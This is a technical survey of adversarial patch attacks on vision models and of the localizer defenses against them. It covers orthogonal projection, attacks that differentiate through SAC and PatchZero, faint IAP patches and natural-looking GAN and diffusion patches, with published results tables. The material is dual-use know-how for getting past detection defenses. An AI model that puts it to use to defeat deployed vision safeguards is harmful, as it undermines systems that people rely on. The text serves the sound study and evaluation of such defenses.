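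In the two-value example, a full model step of (3, −4) raises detection by 4 units, and four localizer steps of (0, 1) bring it back. The net movement is (3, 0), the same as with λ = 4, but the attacker did not have to know 4 in advance. The weakness is that most of the updates undo damage done by another. If the steps are too large, the patch can swing back and forth between fooling the model and escaping the localizer without ever doing both at once.

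Projection avoids this by removing the conflict before the step. If g_m is the gradient of L_model and g_l is the gradient of L_loc, the attacker moves along

g = g_m − [(g_m · g_l) / (g_l · g_l)] g_l

The subtracted part is the component of g_m along g_l. The remainder is perpendicular to g_l, so a small step along it leaves L_loc unchanged. In the example, g_m · g_l = −4 and g_l · g_l = 1, so g = (3, −4) + 4(0, 1) = (3, 0). The attack recalculates the factor, here 4, from the gradients at every step.

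In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues introduced an attack of this kind in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They argued that attacks with several goals often over-optimize one and do worse on another. While the classifier still classifies the image correctly, their attack follows the classifier's gradient with the detector's component removed. Once the classifier is wrong, it follows the detector's gradient with the classifier's component removed. They tested the attack on four detection defenses and reduced the accuracy of each to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the attacked images. Like Carlini and Wagner, they studied changes to whole images, so the result shows how much a better search can achieve but not how well patch segmenters would resist it.

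Projection alone only keeps detection at its current level. If the localizer marks the whole patch at the start, moving by (3, 0) leaves it marked, so the attack also needs steps that lower detection. When the two gradients point partly in the same direction, their shared component helps with both goals, so an attacker may prefer to subtract it only when g_m · g_l is negative. If the gradients are exactly opposed, nothing is left after the subtraction, and no small change to the patch improves either goal without harming the other.

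Taking signs can undo a projection too. Suppose the localizer's gradient is (1, 2) and the projected step is (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The signs of the step are (1, −1), and moving in that direction changes L_loc by 1 − 2 = −1, so detection rises. Projection can also fail against a segmenter, because L_loc summarizes many pixels and a step that keeps the average constant may lower most scores while pushing a few above the threshold.

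### One loss through the complete pipeline

The remaining option is to differentiate the model's loss through the entire defense, without a separate localizer loss. Liu and colleagues attacked SAC this way. Xu, Xiao and colleagues did the same to their own removal defense in *PatchZero*, but approximated the threshold differently.

PatchZero uses a larger segmenter than SAC, a network called PSPNet, and has no shape completion. It marks pixels with a threshold of 0.5, widens the mask by a few pixels to catch missed borders, and fills the marked area with the average pixel value of the dataset. Leaving the widening aside, if μ is that average, the model receives

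uᵢ = (1 − M̂ᵢ) x'ᵢ + M̂ᵢ μ

As in the attack on SAC, a marked pixel can influence the model only through the mask. The effect of patch pixel j on uᵢ by that route equals

−(x'ᵢ − μ) · ∂M̂ᵢ/∂x'ⱼ

The factor x'ᵢ − μ is the difference between the patch pixel and the fill that would replace it. If they are equal, uncovering the pixel doesn't change the model's input, so hiding it from the localizer doesn't lower the loss. If a patch starts as a flat square of the average color and the localizer marks all of it, the patch therefore gets no gradient toward escaping detection, even if escape would be easy.

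The true derivative of M̂ is zero almost everywhere because of the threshold. Xu and colleagues keep the threshold when computing the output but replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, when computing the gradient. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced. Xu and colleagues believed the sigmoid gives a stronger attack than the straight-through estimator used on SAC, but they could not compare the defenses directly because SAC's code was not yet public.

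Whether they are right probably depends on how steep the sigmoid is. If it is 1/(1 + e^(−k(p − 0.5))) with k = 1, its slope stays between 0.235 and 0.25 for every probability from 0 to 1, so it acts almost like a scaled-down straight-through estimator. With k = 20, the slope is 5 at the threshold but only about 0.0009 at p = 1. The attack then concentrates on borderline pixels and gets almost no gradient from pixels with probabilities near 0 or 1. When Liu and colleagues tried a smooth threshold at a different point in SAC's pipeline, it generally made their attack weaker.

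Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero on two image classification datasets, ImageNet (1,000 classes of everyday pictures) and RESISC-45 (45 classes of aerial scenes). The patches covered 2% of each ImageNet image and 9% of each RESISC-45 image, at random positions. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The scores are classification accuracy in percent, and the surviving gain is calculated from them.

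| Dataset and attack | No defense | PatchZero, non-adaptive attack | PatchZero, adaptive attack | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 | 67% |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 | 90% |
| RESISC-45, PGD | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 93% |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 90% |

The unprotected ImageNet classifier scored 81.62% on clean images. When the true patch location replaced the localizer's mask, it scored 81.42% under PGD, so a perfect mask would have kept accuracy almost unchanged. Nearly all of the 26-point gap between that score and the score under the adaptive attack must therefore come from errors in the mask. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the adaptive patches went unmarked, were only partly erased, or made the defense erase useful parts of the picture.

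The PGD attack had 100 steps of size 0.01, just enough to take a pixel from black to white once if every step moved it in the same direction. An attack with conflicting goals is likely to need more or larger steps, since pixels may have to reverse direction, so these adaptive scores may overstate PatchZero's robustness.

### Attacking the localizer and the model separately

Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, described an ideal defense as one that moves any input to the nearest input in the natural distribution. It would leave natural images unchanged and replace only pixels that could not plausibly occur. The later version of the paper, *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2024), develops this idea into a framework called OODSmoother, in which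 the localizer is an "OOD oracle" that decides which pixels are out of distribution.

Separating the localizer from the rest of the defense makes it natural to attack it directly, with its own loss alongside the protected model's. PatchZero's training did not include such an attack. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker can always adapt to the finished defense, but argued that the segmenter learns to find adaptive patches after enough rounds of training against them. Those patches all came from the end-to-end attack, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who gives the localizer a separate loss.

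Feng and colleagues propose a defense, SemPrior, that gives the localizer explicit knowledge about the meaning of a scene, which they argue trained patch detectors struggle to learn. They had already argued in their 2022 paper for adding several checks, each of which rules out some patches without affecting natural images. Each check gives an attacker one more condition to satisfy. This could make effective patches rarer, but it also makes the joint objective harder to optimize, and the two effects look alike in a table of scores.

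### When a failed search looks like a robust defense

An adaptive attack can fail because no patch fools both the model and the localizer, or because the search missed the patches that do. The protected model scores high in both cases.

The 2022 paper contains a clear example of a missed patch. Its defense looks for unusually fine detail, many bright hues close together, and colors that are rare in the training images. The tests used a Faster R-CNN detector on scenes from the CARLA simulator. A patch reduced mAP from 44.67 to 19.33 without the defense, but the same kind of patch left mAP at 44.33 with it. Feng and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks. One used a grayscale patch split by a white cross and reduced mAP to 38.00. The other allowed the cross to be any single color and the rest of the patch to have muted colors. After every update, it clamped each pixel to the nearest color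 the defense would accept. This attack left mAP at 43.33.

The clamping attack should have been at least as strong as the grayscale attack. Gray pixels have no saturation, so as long as the defense accepts every shade of gray, the clamping attack could have produced any grayscale patch, yet it produced a weaker one. If Feng and colleagues had run only the clamping attack, they would have measured a surviving gain of 96% instead of the 75% that remains under the grayscale attack.

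Another of their tests suggests that the color clamping was the cause. With both color checks switched off, the attacks differed mainly in whether the cross had to be white. The attack that could choose the cross's color reduced mAP to 18.33, compared with 31.33 for the white cross, so more freedom helped when nothing interfered with the updates. With clamping, an update might move a pixel toward bright red, but the clamp would restore its previous color, and the next update would repeat the move. Feng and colleagues suggest adding the checks to the loss as extra terms instead, and running more than the 100 steps they used.

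The same reasoning applies to the PatchZero results. PGD could change pixels by any amount, while AutoPGD could change them by at most 0.3, so PGD could have produced any patch that AutoPGD did. Yet AutoPGD reduced the undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 9.40%, while PGD reduced it only to 14.35%. PGD had therefore not found the best patch even without a defense. Against the defended classifier, PGD left accuracy almost 15 points lower than AutoPGD did. An evaluator who picked the attack that did best on the undefended model would have reported a surviving gain of 90% for ImageNet, instead of 67%.

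A poor localizer can also be hard to attack. Xu and colleagues noticed that early in training their segmenter produced more or less random gradients, which misdirected any attack that used them. They therefore trained it on non-adaptive patches first and switched to adaptive ones when it began to converge. An adaptive attack on the half-trained segmenter might have done badly, even though the segmenter was at its weakest. Adding the localizer's gradient can make an attack worse, and an evaluator can detect this by comparing the adaptive attack with the non-adaptive one. An informed attacker can always reuse the non-adaptive patch, so if the defense scores higher against the adaptive attack, the search for an adaptive patch has failed.

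It helps to record how many patches fool the unprotected model, how many escape the localizer, and how many do both. If half fool the model and half escape, the share that does both could be anywhere from zero to 50%. A share near zero would suggest that the attack usually achieves one goal at the expense of the other. Changing λ or using projection might then produce patches that do both. If the patches that escape never fool the unprotected model, the goals may really conflict, and better optimization would help less.

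Attacks commonly fail because their loss is too complicated. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in 2020, they advised attackers to keep the objective as simple as possible, because a loss with one term for every part of a defense is hard to optimize and tune. They also recommended a loss that reliably rises as the attack gets closer to success. Against one detector, they dropped the separate evasion term and pushed the classifier's outputs for the attacked image toward those of a clean image from another class. Matching those outputs fools the classifier and leaves little evidence for the detector to use. No single recipe worked on all thirteen defenses, so running a standard attack on a new localizer without adapting it is a weak test.

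One way to check the attack without knowing anything about the localizer is to enlarge the patch until it covers the entire image. Nothing of the original then remains, so the classifier's accuracy must fall to chance, whether or not the defense erases the patch. If accuracy stays well above chance, the attack or its code is broken.

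## Low-contrast patches

An attacker can also get past a localizer by making the patch faint. With a small perturbation budget ε, the patch looks like a slight disturbance instead of a square of bright noise. At ε = 16/255, for example, a pixel's brightness can change by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

### Why a segmenter can miss a faint patch

A segmenter learns whatever separates patch pixels from ordinary ones in its training images. If the training patches were unrestricted, they contain sharp contrasts between neighboring pixels, and the segmenter can achieve a low training loss by detecting those contrasts. The loss doesn't penalize it for missing the same pattern at a tenth of the strength. Ordinary texture in the training images, such as gravel or leaves, may even make it less sensitive to weak patterns.

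Suppose the segmenter assigns a patch with budget ε a logit of −5 + 20ε and marks anything above 0. It then marks the patch only when ε is above 0.25. Lowering ε also weakens the patch's effect on the protected model. If the true class leads by 4 and the patch reduces that lead by 40ε, the attack succeeds only when ε is above 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the attack succeeds and the segmenter doesn't mark the patch. A defender can eliminate this range by making the segmenter more sensitive to faint patches or the protected model less sensitive to them.

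A linear model shows why faint patches tend to be large, although real networks aren't linear. If each pixel can change by at most ε, a patch can change the model's output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the patch's pixels. When the weights are similar in size, cutting ε from 1 to 16/255 reduces this maximum by a factor of about 16, so the patch would need about 16 times the area to make up for it.

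A small perturbation budget lowers the attack's success rate more on some models than on others. Dutta and Zhang ran PGD at ε = 16/255 with patches covering 14% of the image. The attack produced the chosen label on 97.8% of images with ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, but on only 70.5% with Swin Transformer Base, a newer architecture. Karmon and colleagues' unrestricted attack, LaVAN, reached 100% on both.

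The segmenter's side of the example also has some support from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, in which Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to detect changes spread over a whole image. Detectors trained at a large ε generalized poorly to a small one, while the reverse worked reasonably well.

### SAC at smaller budgets

Liu and colleagues expected attackers to try low-contrast patches. They ran adaptive attacks on xView against the SAC segmenter they had trained at ε = 1, using budgets from 0.1 to 1 and patches 50, 75 and 100 pixels wide. SAC's mAP fell as the patches faded, but SAC still gave a significant gain over no defense. The gain should shrink as ε falls, both because SAC's mAP drops and because a fainter patch does less damage to an undefended detector.

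The fall in mAP also shows that the attack at ε = 1 missed some better patches, since it could have produced any of the fainter ones. This is probably because PGD without a limit on contrast moves toward extreme pixel values that the segmenter recognizes easily. SAC's surviving gains of 94% to 96% on xView are therefore too high, even as estimates for an attacker with no such limit.

The attacks at small budgets were not especially strong either. Liu and colleagues used 200 steps of ε/200, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. In their main test, the steps were twice as large relative to the budget.

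Liu and colleagues reply that SAC is flexible, and that training the segmenter with a smaller ε would protect better against imperceptible patches. They give no scores for this, but Xu and colleagues have indirect evidence that it would help. They trained three versions of PatchZero's segmenter, each on non-adaptive patches from a different attack, and tested every version against all three attacks. PGD and AutoPGD produced patches with high pixel values, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small changes that fool the classifier, produced subtler ones. The scores are ImageNet accuracy in percent.

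| Segmenter trained on | PGD patches | AutoPGD patches | Carlini–Wagner patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.07 | 80.18 | 71.67 |
| AutoPGD | 81.07 | 81.13 | 66.97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 80.71 | 80.72 | 77.41 |

Training on the subtle patches reduced performance against bright ones by less than half a point and improved it against subtle ones by 5.7 to 10.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a detector that can find subtle patches will also find patches that are more distinct.

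Training with a lower ε may not be enough by itself. Xu and colleagues' main tests used an ε of 0.3 for AutoPGD and 1 for PGD. If they used the same settings for the low-contrast patches, the segmenter trained with the smaller ε did worse on those patches. All of these attacks were non-adaptive.

Erasing a faint patch with a black square also removes a part of the picture that was still mostly intact. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defense could reconstruct the region instead.

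### How IAP makes a patch hard to see

Dutta and Zhang think a uniform limit on every pixel is the wrong way to hide a targeted patch, because producing a chosen label takes large changes somewhere. Their attack, Invisible Adversarial Patch (IAP), allows any value in the normal pixel range and is designed to put the large changes where people are unlikely to notice them.

IAP first chooses a position. For every possible location of the patch, it adds up a ratio over the pixels p that the patch would cover:

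G = Σ J(p) / S(p)

J(p) measures how much the model relies on that part of the image to recognize the true class. IAP gets it from Grad-CAM, a method that weights the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer by their influence on the class score, adds them together and keeps the positive part. S(p) estimates how easily a person would notice a change:

S(p) = 1 / (σ(p) + c)

Here σ is the square root of the smaller of two standard deviations, one between horizontal neighbors and one between vertical neighbors, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Busy texture varies in both directions, so it has a large σ and a low sensitivity. The upright edge of a door varies sharply from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so its σ is close to zero and IAP treats changes there as conspicuous.

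Dividing by S is the same as multiplying by σ + c, so the best position combines high attention with busy texture. If we ignore c, fur with an attention of 0.6 and a σ of 0.3 contributes 0.18 per pixel. A smooth surface with an attention of 0.9 and a σ of 0.05 contributes 0.045, even though the model relies on it more.

The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels at the chosen position. IAP then changes it to reduce the loss

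L = w₁ · CE(target) − w₂ · CE(true) + w₃ · mean over P of S · |x − x'|

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives a label high probability. The first two terms push the model toward the target label and away from the true one. The last term penalizes visible change, and it penalizes the same change more on a smooth surface than in busy texture. At first, raising w₃ makes the patch less visible and slightly less effective. If w₃ is too high, the penalty dominates the loss, and the patch becomes more visible and even less effective.

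The update is

δ ← clip( δ − η · ḡ · δ / S )

where η is the step size and ḡ is the loss gradient averaged over the red, green and blue channels. Averaging means that all three channels of a pixel are multiplied by the same factor, 1 − η · ḡ / S. A brown pixel with values (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might become (0.72, 0.36, 0.12), which is brighter but has the same base color. Dutta and Zhang rely on people being fairly indifferent to changes in the brightness of a color. The rule has limits that follow from the formula. A black pixel stays black whatever the gradient is, and a pixel that hits the top of the range shifts in color, because clipping cuts one channel before the others.

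IAP stops when the model gives the target label 90% confidence, or after 1,000 updates, and it can restart up to three times with a new step size. On Swin Transformer Base it took 379 updates on average, or about 19 seconds per image on one GPU.

Most of the invisibility comes from the update rule. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts each color channel separately, the attack succeeded slightly more often but the patches were much easier to see. Larger patches succeeded more often and were less visible. On the same model, patches covering 14% of the image succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for patches covering 2%.

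*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on object detectors that penalizes both the patch's area and texture that is inconsistent with the scene, on the assumption that each penalty makes the patch harder for a trained detector to recognize. The results for IAP suggest that small size and consistent texture are competing aims, since a smaller patch needs stronger changes to have the same effect.

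### IAP against six defenses

For the main ImageNet tests, Dutta and Zhang used 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly, one from each class, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. The patches were 84 × 84 pixels and the target label was "toaster". They made the patches using an undefended ResNet-50 and then passed the attacked images through each defense. The scores are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender.

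| Defense | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | PGD, ε = 16/255 | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 100 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 3.8 | 11.6 | 100 |
| Jedi | 46.8 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 0.3 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4 | 54.0 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 53.2 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 39.8 | 92.1 | 98.6 |

Jedi looks for high-entropy regions, Jujutsu looks for regions with an unusual influence on the classifier, and DIFFender and DiffPAD use image-generating diffusion models to find and repair patches.

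The plain low-budget attack already succeeds more than 90% of the time against Jujutsu, DIFFender and DiffPAD, and IAP adds only a few percentage points. SAC, however, stops most PGD patches at 16/255, a smaller budget than any in Liu and colleagues' test, but has no effect on IAP's success. Low contrast alone therefore does not explain how IAP evades SAC.

One possible explanation is that SAC's segmenter learned to recognize PGD noise, even when the noise is weak. PGD changes each color channel separately, which produces colored speckle, while IAP only brightens or darkens what is already there. But the two attacks differ in several ways, so these scores can't show which difference matters.

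Dutta and Zhang do not state which SAC weights they used on ImageNet, or whether they retrained any of the defenses on faint patches. Liu and colleagues trained SAC for object detection on other datasets, so a poor fit to ImageNet could have contributed to the result. It cannot be the whole reason, because the same setup stopped nearly all the bright patches of the same size. The patch's width does not explain the result either. SAC's search on COCO includes squares of 75 and 100 pixels but not 84. With a perfect mask from the segmenter, however, shape completion would still cover an 84 × 84 patch in its second round. A 100 × 100 square around the patch differs from that mask by 2,944 pixels, or 29% of the square's area, and the second round allows 37%.

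IAP's ASR is slightly higher against SAC, Jujutsu and DIFFender than with no defense, by at most half a point, and the paper doesn't explain why. Dutta and Zhang define ASR as a share of all correctly classified images, so a defense that changed nothing would leave it at 99.5%. They may have tested the defenses only on patches that had already worked, or the defenses may have changed the prediction to "toaster" on a few images where the patch had failed.

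An attack counts as successful here only if the image is labeled "toaster", so the 21.4% of images on which Jedi stopped IAP may include some that were given a different wrong label.

IAP is a non-adaptive attack. It uses no information about the defenses, and its loss has no localizer term, so keeping SAC's weights secret would not have stopped it. An attacker who knew the defenses could score at least as well against these versions by reusing the same patches. The scores don't show how well the defenses would do after training on faint patches.

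An attacker without the protected model's weights can also use a version of IAP. Dutta and Zhang started the patches on ResNet-50 and refined them with up to 12,000 queries to the model under attack. Five undefended classifiers gave 89% to 97% of images a wrong label, but the patches were more visible than those from the original attack. LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, was 0.22 to 0.27 inside the patch, compared with 0.12 for the original attack on ResNet-50 and 0.24 for PGD at 16/255.

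Many localizers assume that a patch draws the classifier's attention, and Dutta and Zhang used Grad-CAM to check whether IAP's patches do. On average across four classifiers, the point of highest attention lay outside the patch in about 70% of images. For ResNet-50, the model used in the defense tests, this figure was only 53.7%, so the patch still contained the peak in almost half the images. Jujutsu and digital watermarking stopped the attack far less often than that, so a shift in attention can't be the only reason they failed.

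### Human observers and printed patches

Dutta and Zhang also tested whether people could see the patches. They showed 28 participants 20 pairs of images, each with one clean and one attacked version. Ten pairs used IAP and ten used PGD at 16/255. For each pair, participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked attacked. They identified the attacked image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the PGD pairs. All the participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples, so the low rate for IAP is unlikely to reflect inexperience.

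These results don't reliably predict which patches a localizer will find. People comparing two pictures spotted almost all the PGD patches, and SAC stopped most of them, but Jujutsu and DIFFender let about 95% through.

All of these patches were digital, and there is much less evidence on printed ones. For the physical test, Dutta and Zhang began with a picture of a sticker instead of the scene's own pixels, and trained each patch to work at several positions. They tested the printed patches on five kinds of object, with five images of each from varying viewpoints. On average, 70% of the attacks succeeded, but they counted any wrong label as a success and used no defense.

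The test shows that the optimization can produce a working sticker, but it doesn't show that an invisible patch survives printing. An invisible patch has to match the exact pixels underneath it, and those change with the camera's angle and the light. A printer or a shadow can also erase a shift of only 16 brightness levels.

### Faint patches with a localizer loss

Every IAP patch already got past SAC as Dutta and Zhang ran it, so a localizer loss would not have helped there. It would matter more against a segmenter retrained on faint patches. A small perturbation budget leaves the attacker less room to both fool the model and evade the segmenter. But a faint patch also starts closer to going unmarked, so with a hinge loss, the localizer penalty would reach zero sooner and leave more of the updates for fooling the model. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

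A published attack that combines low contrast with a separate loss for a trained patch segmenter is hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. For changes to whole images, Metzen and colleagues built one in 2017. Each update followed

(1 − s) · sign(∇L_model) + s · sign(∇L_det)

where L_det rises as the detector becomes less likely to flag the image, and s sets the balance. At s = 0.5, a pixel moves only if both gradients push it the same way, since opposite signs cancel. The attack needed steps a quarter of the usual size to work. Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector against this attack with random values of s, and report that this counteracted it.

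For patches, the closest test is Liu and colleagues' budget test on xView, but it used only the detector's loss. Xu and colleagues also attacked PatchZero end to end at ε = 0.3 with an object detector on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. Without a defense, 120 × 120 patches cut AP, averaged over classes and several IoU thresholds, from 49.2 to 6.5. PatchZero restored it to 41.5 against non-adaptive patches and 35.1 against adaptive ones, so 82% of its gain survived the adaptive attack. On the aerial scenes of RESISC-45, with AutoPGD at the same budget, the segmenter still found 98.8% of patch pixels under adaptive attack, down from 99.8%. But a budget of 0.3 allows changes of 76 brightness levels, which is far from faint, and the segmenter had been trained against adaptive patches.

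*SpaNN* (2025) proposes a detector for images containing one or more patches and tests it against an adaptive attack. The attack includes the detector's score in its objective but has no stated limit on contrast. Patches optimized to escape detection were less effective against the protected model, but they got past several other detectors that the attack had not targeted, including one based on Jedi.

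## Texture-matched and natural-looking patches

A patch can change every pixel beneath it by a large amount and still look ordinary. Examples are a square of tweed on a tweed coat and a photograph of a dog on a T-shirt. Neither resembles the noise on which Liu and colleagues trained SAC. Attackers make such patches either by penalizing differences between the patch and the texture around it, or by searching among the pictures that an image generator produces.

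### Matching the surrounding texture

A simple version of the penalty compares statistics of the patch with those of the image around it. The attacker raises

J = L_model(f(x'), y) − λ · ‖T(δ) − T(s)‖²

Here s is a strip of the image surrounding the patch, and T is a list of texture statistics, such as the average color and the average difference between neighboring pixels. Suppose neighboring pixels differ by 0.02 on average in a plain coat and by 0.40 in a noise patch. That statistic alone adds 0.38², or about 0.14, to the noise patch's penalty. A smoother patch with an average difference of 0.05 adds only 0.0009. With λ = 10, the optimizer prefers the noise patch only if it raises the model's loss by about 1.4 more than the smoother patch does.

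The penalty discourages contrast with the surroundings but doesn't rule out any patch. The attacker can still arrange the pixels in any way that keeps their statistics similar to those of the surroundings. This requires knowing what the surroundings will look like, which is realistic for a patch sewn onto a particular coat but not for one meant to work in any scene.

Many attacks use a weaker penalty called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels in the patch without comparing the patch to its surroundings. This makes the patch smoother but not necessarily natural-looking. AdvPatch, a standard attack on person detectors, includes this penalty and still produces garish squares.

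*Diffusion to Confusion* describes a stricter attack, LAP, which scores a patch on its color, edges and texture and uses the score to limit how noticeable the changes are. This can make the attack much weaker. The supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024) reports that the detector YOLOv5 still had an AP of 74.59 under a LAP flower patch, compared with 49.65 under AdvPatch, although the flower patch was larger.

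Texture matching seems best suited to evading localizers that look for regions unlike their surroundings. PAD is one of these, but it stayed relatively robust when Zheng and colleagues constrained patches to match their context.

### GNAP: searching a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, an attacker can keep the generator and search for a latent vector whose image fools the protected model.

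Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, introduced an attack of this kind, now usually called GNAP. The patch is P = G(z), where G is the generator, with fixed weights, and z is the latent vector. The attack starts from a random z and minimizes

L = mean over images of max_j (objectness_j × person probability_j) + 0.1 · TV(P)

The index j runs over the detector's boxes, and TV is total variation. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.8 scores 0.72. Using only the highest-scoring box in each image saves computation, and pushing that score down eventually hides everyone in the picture. The attack passes the gradient back through the detector and the generator to z, and updates

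z ← clip( z − η · ∇L, −τ, τ )

where η is the step size. The generator was BigGAN, which takes a latent vector of 120 numbers and a class label, usually "dog" in these experiments. Its output has 128 × 128 pixels with three color values each, or 49,152 values in all. An unrestricted attacker can set each value separately, while a GNAP attacker has only 120 numbers to adjust. If the detector's gradient pointed in a random direction, 120 directions would capture only about 5% of its length. Real gradients aren't random and z can move a long way, but most noise patterns are simply out of reach.

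The limit τ also restricts the attacker, but only slightly at its usual setting. Training draws each entry of z from a standard normal distribution, so nearly all entries lie between −4 and 4. Hu and colleagues set τ to 50, which permits vectors far outside that range. A smaller τ makes the patch more realistic but weakens the attack.

Hu and colleagues tested GNAP on YOLOv2, an older detector. They treated the detector's boxes on clean images as correct, so the clean mAP was 100 by definition. A plain gray square reduced it to 72.66 just by covering part of each person, while GNAP reduced it to 12.06 and AdvPatch to 2.13. GNAP therefore did far more than block the view, although its restrictions made it about 10 points less effective than AdvPatch.

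In *DAP* (2023), Guesmi, Ding and colleagues argue that a GAN's limited latent space makes it hard to find a patch that is effective, inconspicuous and robust to real-world conditions. This difficulty may depend on the generator and the task. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) reports that TnT, which attacks image classifiers using a generator trained on flowers, had up to three times the success rate of Karmon and colleagues' LaVAN. A small latent space can also help an attacker who has no access to gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) searches a GAN's latent space with an evolution strategy, which tries variations of the latent vector and moves toward those that work best.

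### DM-NAP: searching a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in steps, often guided by a text prompt. DM-NAP, the attack introduced in *Diffusion to Confusion*, uses Stable Diffusion to draw an initial patch from a prompt such as "a high quality photo of a Pomeranian". It then repeats four steps:

1. It adds noise to the patch, up to about the halfway level of the diffusion process.
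2. The diffusion model removes the noise in three steps, guided by the same prompt.
3. The attack pastes the result onto the people in the training images and computes a detector loss like GNAP's.
4. It passes the gradient back through the denoising steps and updates the patch.

The noise in the first step follows

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · n

where x₀ is the patch, n is random noise and a falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level rises. At a = 0.25, the patch keeps half its strength and the noise has a weight of about 0.87. Fine adversarial detail is therefore likely to disappear unless the diffusion model draws it again. DM-NAP doesn't confine the attacker to a short list of numbers, but it does remove patterns that cannot survive being redrawn as a picture of the prompt.

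If the noise level is below about 30% of the full diffusion process, the patches look like GNAP's, and above about 70% the gradients vanish. The prompt is necessary for a natural appearance but seems to weaken the attack only slightly. On YOLOv4-tiny, the dog patch reduced mAP to 8.45. Dropping the prompt after the first image gave 8.21 but made the patch look unnatural, while a car prompt gave 7.75.

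Participants in a survey of 114 people rated DM-NAP patches natural in 69% of votes, compared with 14% for GNAP and 3% for AdvPatch. As with IAP, human judgments don't reliably predict whether a localizer will find a patch.

### Natural-looking patches in the 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tests both attacks alongside conspicuous ones on person detection. It covers eleven defenses, thirteen attacks and eleven object detectors. Eight attacks produced one patch for each detector, and the other five produced six patches between them, for a total of 94. Zheng and colleagues pasted each patch into 1,000 images from COCO and INRIA-Person, a pedestrian dataset, which gave 94,000 attacked images. They optimized the patches with full access to the detectors, but in these tests they did not adapt them to the defenses.

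The next table compares AdvPatch with the two natural-looking attacks. AP is for person detection, and mask overlap is the mask IoU in percent, pooled over all images.

| Defense | AP, AdvPatch | AP, GNAP | AP, DM-NAP | Overlap, AdvPatch | Overlap, GNAP | Overlap, DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 | – | – | – |
| SAC | 52.37 | 73.47 | 71.42 | 20.92 | 0.07 | 1.32 |
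| Adyolo | 57.34 | 75.48 | 72.16 | 17.85 | 4.61 | 1.84 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 81.26 | 74.01 | 65.18 | 10.59 | 35.01 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 83.15 | 84.59 | 21.35 | 25.45 | 18.60 |
| NutNet | 72.32 | 80.50 | 81.32 | 20.80 | 38.86 | 13.04 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | 67.51 | 72.08 | 8.34 | 13.80 | 7.74 |

Adyolo and NAPGuard are object detectors trained to draw boxes around patches. PAD looks for regions that don't fit the scene, and NutNet looks for regions that a network trained on clean images fails to reconstruct.

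SAC misses GNAP almost completely, with an overlap of 0.07%, and leaves AP unchanged. It finds part of AdvPatch and raises AP by 18.48 points. With SAC applied, AP is still much lower under AdvPatch (52.37) than under GNAP (73.47), so the more conspicuous AdvPatch would have been better at hiding people from the protected detector.

The same holds for nearly every other defense. Zheng and colleagues also report scores for two other conspicuous attacks, T-SEA and TC-EGA. Comparing each of the two natural-looking attacks with each of the three conspicuous ones under all six defenses gives 36 comparisons, and the natural-looking patch leaves the higher AP in 34. Both exceptions occur with DM-NAP against NAPGuard, where AP is 74.01, compared with 74.36 for AdvPatch and 79.21 for T-SEA.

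The improvements under natural-looking patches are small partly because these patches lower AP less. Without patches or defenses, the detectors averaged an AP of 92.70. GNAP lowered this by 19 points and AdvPatch by 59. PAD recovers 9.67 points under GNAP, or 50% of the loss, and 34.47 points under AdvPatch, or 59%. Under DM-NAP it recovers 62%. In *PAD*, Jing (2024) had also reported good results against natural-looking patches. SAC recovers 31% of the loss from AdvPatch and essentially none from GNAP or DM-NAP.

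Some of GNAP's damage may come from covering the person, as with the gray square in Hu and colleagues' test. Covering can't explain all of it, because PAD recovers half the loss even though the region it erases still covers the person. DIFFender lowers AP under GNAP by 5.97 points, close to the 6.15-point drop it causes on clean images.

It would be a mistake to conclude that natural-looking patches are always weak. In the tests on YOLOv2 in *Diffusion to Confusion*, the ranking is reversed:

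| Patch | mAP without defense | mAP with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 2.68 | 24.53 |
| GNAP | 12.06 | 16.32 |
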